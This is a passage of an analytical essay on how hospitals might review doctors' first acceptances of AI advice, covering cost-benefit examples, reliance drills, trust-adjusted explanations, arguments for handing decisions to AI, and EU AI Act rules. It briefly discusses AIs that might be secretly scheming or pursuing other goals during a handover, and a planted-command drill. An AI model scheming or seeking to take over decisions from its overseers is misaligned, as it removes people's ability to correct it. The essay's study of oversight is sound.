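High stakes justify as much care in the fiftieth case as in the first. Evidence about how well the software works is thinner at the start, but it improves gradually and gets worse again whenever the software or the patients change. A hospital can collect evidence before anyone accepts an override by running the software silently for a few months and comparing its advice with what happened to patients.

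Only the carry-over effect can make the first acceptance important because it is first, and only if that acceptance changes later decisions more than other acceptances do. This happens in the Pólya urn, where the first acceptance raises the chance of another from 50% to 67%, but one more acceptance after ten acceptances and ten refusals raises it only from 50% to 52%. If each approval instead makes doctors more careless by the same amount, the first matters no more than the fortieth.

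### When a second review is worth its cost

Suppose a review by a second doctor costs 1 unit. Accepted overrides are wrong 2% of the time, the review catches half of the wrong ones, and each wrong acceptance causes a loss of 60 units. The review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 units, less than its cost. But if each wrong acceptance also causes another 60 units of losses in later cases, and catching it prevents those too, the review saves an average of 1.2 units and is worth doing.

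Higher stakes or thinner evidence could produce exactly the same saving, but they would justify reviewing different cases.

| Change to the example | Average saving | Cases worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | None |
| Each mistake costs 120 | 1.2 | All cases with these stakes |
| 4% of acceptances are wrong | 1.2 | Cases of this kind until the evidence improves |
| Each mistake also causes 60 of later losses | 1.2 | Those that influence later decisions |

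With the original loss of 60, review is worthwhile if more than one acceptance in 30 is wrong. Suppose the hospital starts by expecting one in 20 to be wrong, with S = 20. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, its estimate falls to one in 30 after ten correct acceptances. Limited evidence would therefore justify reviewing about the first ten acceptances, provided the hospital finds out whether they were correct.

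One doctor's behavior can't easily explain later losses of 60. In this example, an extra acceptance causes an average loss of at most 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, even if we ignore the patients who benefit from good advice. If accepting once raises her chance of accepting again by 10 percentage points, the top of the range estimated earlier, it would take at least 500 later disagreements to lose 60, and at 4 points it would take at least 1,250. She would also have to remain unaware of the first mistake, because people usually trust an AI less after seeing it fail. Losses this large are more plausible if the first acceptance leads to a hospital-wide rule or to much more dangerous uses.

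Reviewers also make mistakes. If the second doctor reverses one in 50 correct acceptances, and each reversal harms the patient by 20, the average loss is 0.39. The review's net saving then falls from 1.2 to 0.81, which is too little to justify it. The assumption that a reviewer catches half the mistakes may also be too generous. At the 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command, the review would save only 0.33, even with the later losses included.

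### Comparing possible rules

A hospital could use several safeguards, including a second reviewer. Each addresses a different way that one acceptance can lead to another, but each could also make doctors refuse good advice.

| Rule | Main route it addresses | How it could cause unwarranted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor records her view before seeing the AI's | Giving way without noticing | She defends the plan she recorded |
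| Second reviewer | A mistake becoming an example for others | The reviewer reverses good decisions |
| Criteria set in advance | Sliding between similar cases | The criteria exclude cases the AI gets right |
| Outcome review before anyone cites or repeats the case | Precedent and misleading success | Doctors refuse good advice while they wait |
| Permissions that expire | Standing permission | Useful automation stops when a permission lapses |
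| Drills with planted errors | Habit | The AI seems less accurate than it is |
| Help adjusted to trust | Learning too much or too little from outcomes | Warnings discourage people whose trust is justified |

If a doctor records her view before seeing the software's, the hospital can see when she defers to it. She has to do this in every case, because nobody knows whether the software disagrees with her until she has committed to a plan. Recording a view first does not reliably prevent overreliance, however. *Adjust for Trust* had doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms before seeing a simulated AI's diagnosis. They still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. All the doctors made their own diagnosis first, so the experiment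 cannot show how much doing so helped.

A second reviewer adds little if she sees that her colleague and the software agree. She is more likely to catch a mistake if she makes her own diagnosis first, though this takes longer. A hospital could save time by asking for a second opinion only when the doctor and the software disagree, as Kempt and Nagel propose.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers criteria that a hospital could adopt in advance. Under these criteria, a user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question is outside the area where the AI has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if the user has relevant evidence that the AI probably did not consider. Fixed criteria could stop doctors from justifying each acceptance by its similarity to the last one.

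These criteria are a philosophical proposal, and some would be hard to apply. A doctor who accepts an override has, by definition, disagreed with the software. If she is about as reliable as it is, every override meets the condition about comparable authorities, so under these criteria she should never defer automatically. She also nearly always knows something about the patient that is missing from the record. A hospital would have to specify which missing information matters, such as the dialysis catheter that the nurse Adam Hart noticed, or the criteria would permit almost any refusal.

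Reviewing the outcome before colleagues cite a case could stop a lucky success from becoming a precedent. Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but one outcome is weak evidence of how reliable the software is. A good result is 98% likely if the software is right 98% of the time and still 90% likely if it is right 90% of the time. The reviewer also needs to consider how the doctor's own plan would have turned out. Waiting for the result can also do harm. If the hospital tells doctors to refuse similar advice for 30 days while it waits, and the software is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 refusals will be mistakes.

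When a permission expires, someone must decide again whether the software should act alone. This is useful only if that person looks at new evidence, since staff could renew permissions as automatically as they approve commands. An expiry date may also come too late, because a hospital whose staff can no longer do the work themselves has little choice but to renew. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that people who depend on AI may lose both the skill and the motivation to solve problems themselves.

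### Drills and adjusted help

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice to see whether users catch them, much as many companies already test employees with fake scam emails. In one example, the researchers told a language model to give a misleading answer to a medical question. It attributed an abnormal heart sound to a narrowed valve rather than to a hole between two chambers of the heart, the correct answer it usually gave.

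After a drill, an organization would correct any harm and explain to staff what had happened. People who missed the mistake would first get a warning, then training if they kept missing such mistakes. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that organizations may want evidence that drills are worthwhile. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command shows that a drill can reveal how much people miss, but it did not test whether they became more careful afterwards.

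Drills could also make people too suspicious. If the software is wrong in 2% of disagreements and the hospital plants a mistake in another 2%, doctors will see about twice as many mistakes as the software really makes. That gives them reason to trust it less, unless the hospital tells them which mistakes it planted. A planted mistake in a doctor's first few cases could be especially damaging, because she has little other experience with the software. A doctor who refuses all advice would pass every drill, so the hospital should also check how often doctors refuse good advice.

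Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI systems that their employer does not monitor. Drills can also be dangerous, so they suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and running drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

Another approach is to change the help people receive as their trust in the AI changes. In *Adjust for Trust*, the AI gave reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers tested this with a real language model and 60 people, who answered science questions. Half of them got the adjusted help. The table covers only the questions participants reached with low or high trust.

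| Result | Ordinary help | Adjusted help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Adjusting the help reduced both kinds of mistake. In an earlier experiment with a simulated AI, doctors who always saw reasons supporting its diagnosis became less accurate, so a rule that requires an explanation every time could make decisions worse.

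Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In the first experiment with explanations, participants had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. In another, a 10-second pause alone reduced overreliance when trust was high. If a pause works as well as an explanation, it would be a much easier safeguard to implement for rare, dangerous decisions, but it would not suit emergencies in which seconds matter.

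This approach would be difficult to use on a doctor's first case, because participants did not rate their trust until after the first question. A hospital could ask for a rating in advance, but its doctors would often have to update it without knowing whether they or the software had been right. The researchers also tried to infer trust from what happened in earlier questions, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.51). High trust may also be justified, and giving every trusting doctor reasons to doubt excellent software could make their decisions worse.

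### Arguments for handing over decisions

All these rules assume that people should keep deciding case by case. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that in some situations they should not. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He recommends that decision makers who recognize this weakness commit in advance to following the AI's advice. If they don't, he thinks others may make the commitment for them.

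Lange argues nearly the opposite: an AI's output should be one reason among others, though often a very strong one. He considers the argument that a person should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable AI, because mixing the two would make her less accurate. He objects that even a reliable AI may miss something she knows, and that its good record may hide this from her. He adds that staying involved helps experts keep the skills they need to notice mistakes.

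The disagreement depends largely on whether people can tell bad advice from good. Suppose the software is right in 90% of disagreements and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Letting a doctor refuse advice then improves results only if she is more than nine times as likely to refuse wrong advice as right advice. The participants who judged hotel reviews without explanations refused both at almost the same rate. People like them would do better to follow Himmelreich, unless wrongly accepting advice were about nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing it. Someone like Hart, who can point to a specific fact that the software missed, may do much better.

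A commitment to defer is a standing permission, so the hospital needs good evidence before making it. For a new kind of case, the hospital does not yet know whether the software is right 90% of the time. Himmelreich's argument is therefore strongest in familiar cases, where the software has a long record and a first acceptance is least special. The hospital could also let the commitment expire after a software update.

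Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger and former visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including political ones, because they could be wiser, more capable and faster than people. Before that happens, there must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals, and they must have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should also prove themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, before taking over large-scale planning. Until the full handover, people would make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

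People would probably accept many overrides during this consultation period, but a high acceptance rate would be useful evidence of the AI's readiness only if they had judged the advice on its merits and not simply stopped objecting. Rules that require recording people's own views and checking outcomes would therefore make a good handover easier to justify. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that efforts to prevent a handover now could stop it from ever happening. This is a slippery-slope argument against refusal, and it needs the same evidence as the safety officer's argument against acceptance.

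*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses what to do if avoiding deference becomes impractical. Redwood mostly considers AIs doing nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It warns that deferring in a rush would be extremely risky and that more time for safety work would be much better. It suggests deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because such AIs are less likely to be scheming and their work is easier to check. People could also hand over some tasks while keeping others, such as strategy, until later AIs could do them well.

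In this situation, the first full handover would be special even if people formed no habits. Its quality would affect every later decision, because the first AIs would build and align the next ones. Redwood Research hopes that good enough AIs would make each new generation safer, but says it is unclear how easily people could reach that point. People might also be unable to take back control if they had chosen badly. Most of this argument does not apply when a hospital accepts one override, because the hospital can usually refuse the next. The exception is an acceptance that removes the means of refusing later, such as closing the department that used to check the software.

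### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to reject the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 14 does not mention the first use of a system or the first time someone accepts its advice.

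For remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule covers every match, so its justification is the stakes rather than any effect of one acceptance on later ones. Law enforcement, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

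The European Commission's *Article 27* page describes a rule that singles out first use. Public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other users must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty "applies to the first use", but an organization must update the assessment if the facts change. This resembles the argument that a first acceptance deserves special treatment because evidence is thin, but the rule covers an organization's first use of a system. A doctor could accept her first override years later without triggering it. Organizations may also rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, so a weak first assessment could influence later ones.

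A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI systems by having a person approve each decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission confirm that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. One reason was that the technical standards companies can use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standard on quality management came out that month and the rest were still in development.

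The regulation also gives lasting importance to the first sale of a high-risk system. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### Defining "first"

A hospital that wants to treat first acceptances differently has to define what counts as one, and the right definition depends on the reason for the rule. If the concern is that a doctor will come to see herself as someone who follows AI, her first acceptance from any system could matter, and it may have happened before the hospital hired her. If the concern is precedent, the hospital should look at the first acceptance that a team hears about. If the concern is thin evidence, it should look at the first acceptance for each combination of software version and type of decision.

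A rule that counted a new first for each doctor, type of decision and software version could end up covering every disagreement. Suppose a hospital has 200 doctors, its software advises on five types of high-stakes decision, and the vendor updates it four times a year. There could be 200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 firsts a year. If the software contradicts each doctor 20 times a year, there would also be 4,000 disagreements.

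A broader definition takes less work to apply but is easier to evade. If only a "significant" update restarts the count, a vendor could make a series of small changes that add up to very different software. The hospital could instead test each version on the same set of old cases and restart the count when the answers change by more than an agreed amount. It would also have to define "high-stakes" before anyone sees the advice, or doctors could avoid the extra work by classifying a dangerous decision as routine.

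The rule should apply to a doctor's first disagreements with the software, whether the doctor then accepts or refuses its recommendation. If only acceptance requires a second opinion, a busy doctor can save time by refusing, even when the software is right. The Home Office's immigration tool creates the opposite incentive, to accept. Reviewing both responses would avoid favoring either and help the hospital learn whether refusals were mistakes.

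If this hospital reviewed the first ten disagreements across all doctors for each type of decision after each update, it would need 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 reviews a year instead of 4,000. Most doctors' first acceptances would get no special treatment, so the hospital would miss any lasting effect on an individual doctor. But it would concentrate its reviews where it knows least about the software.
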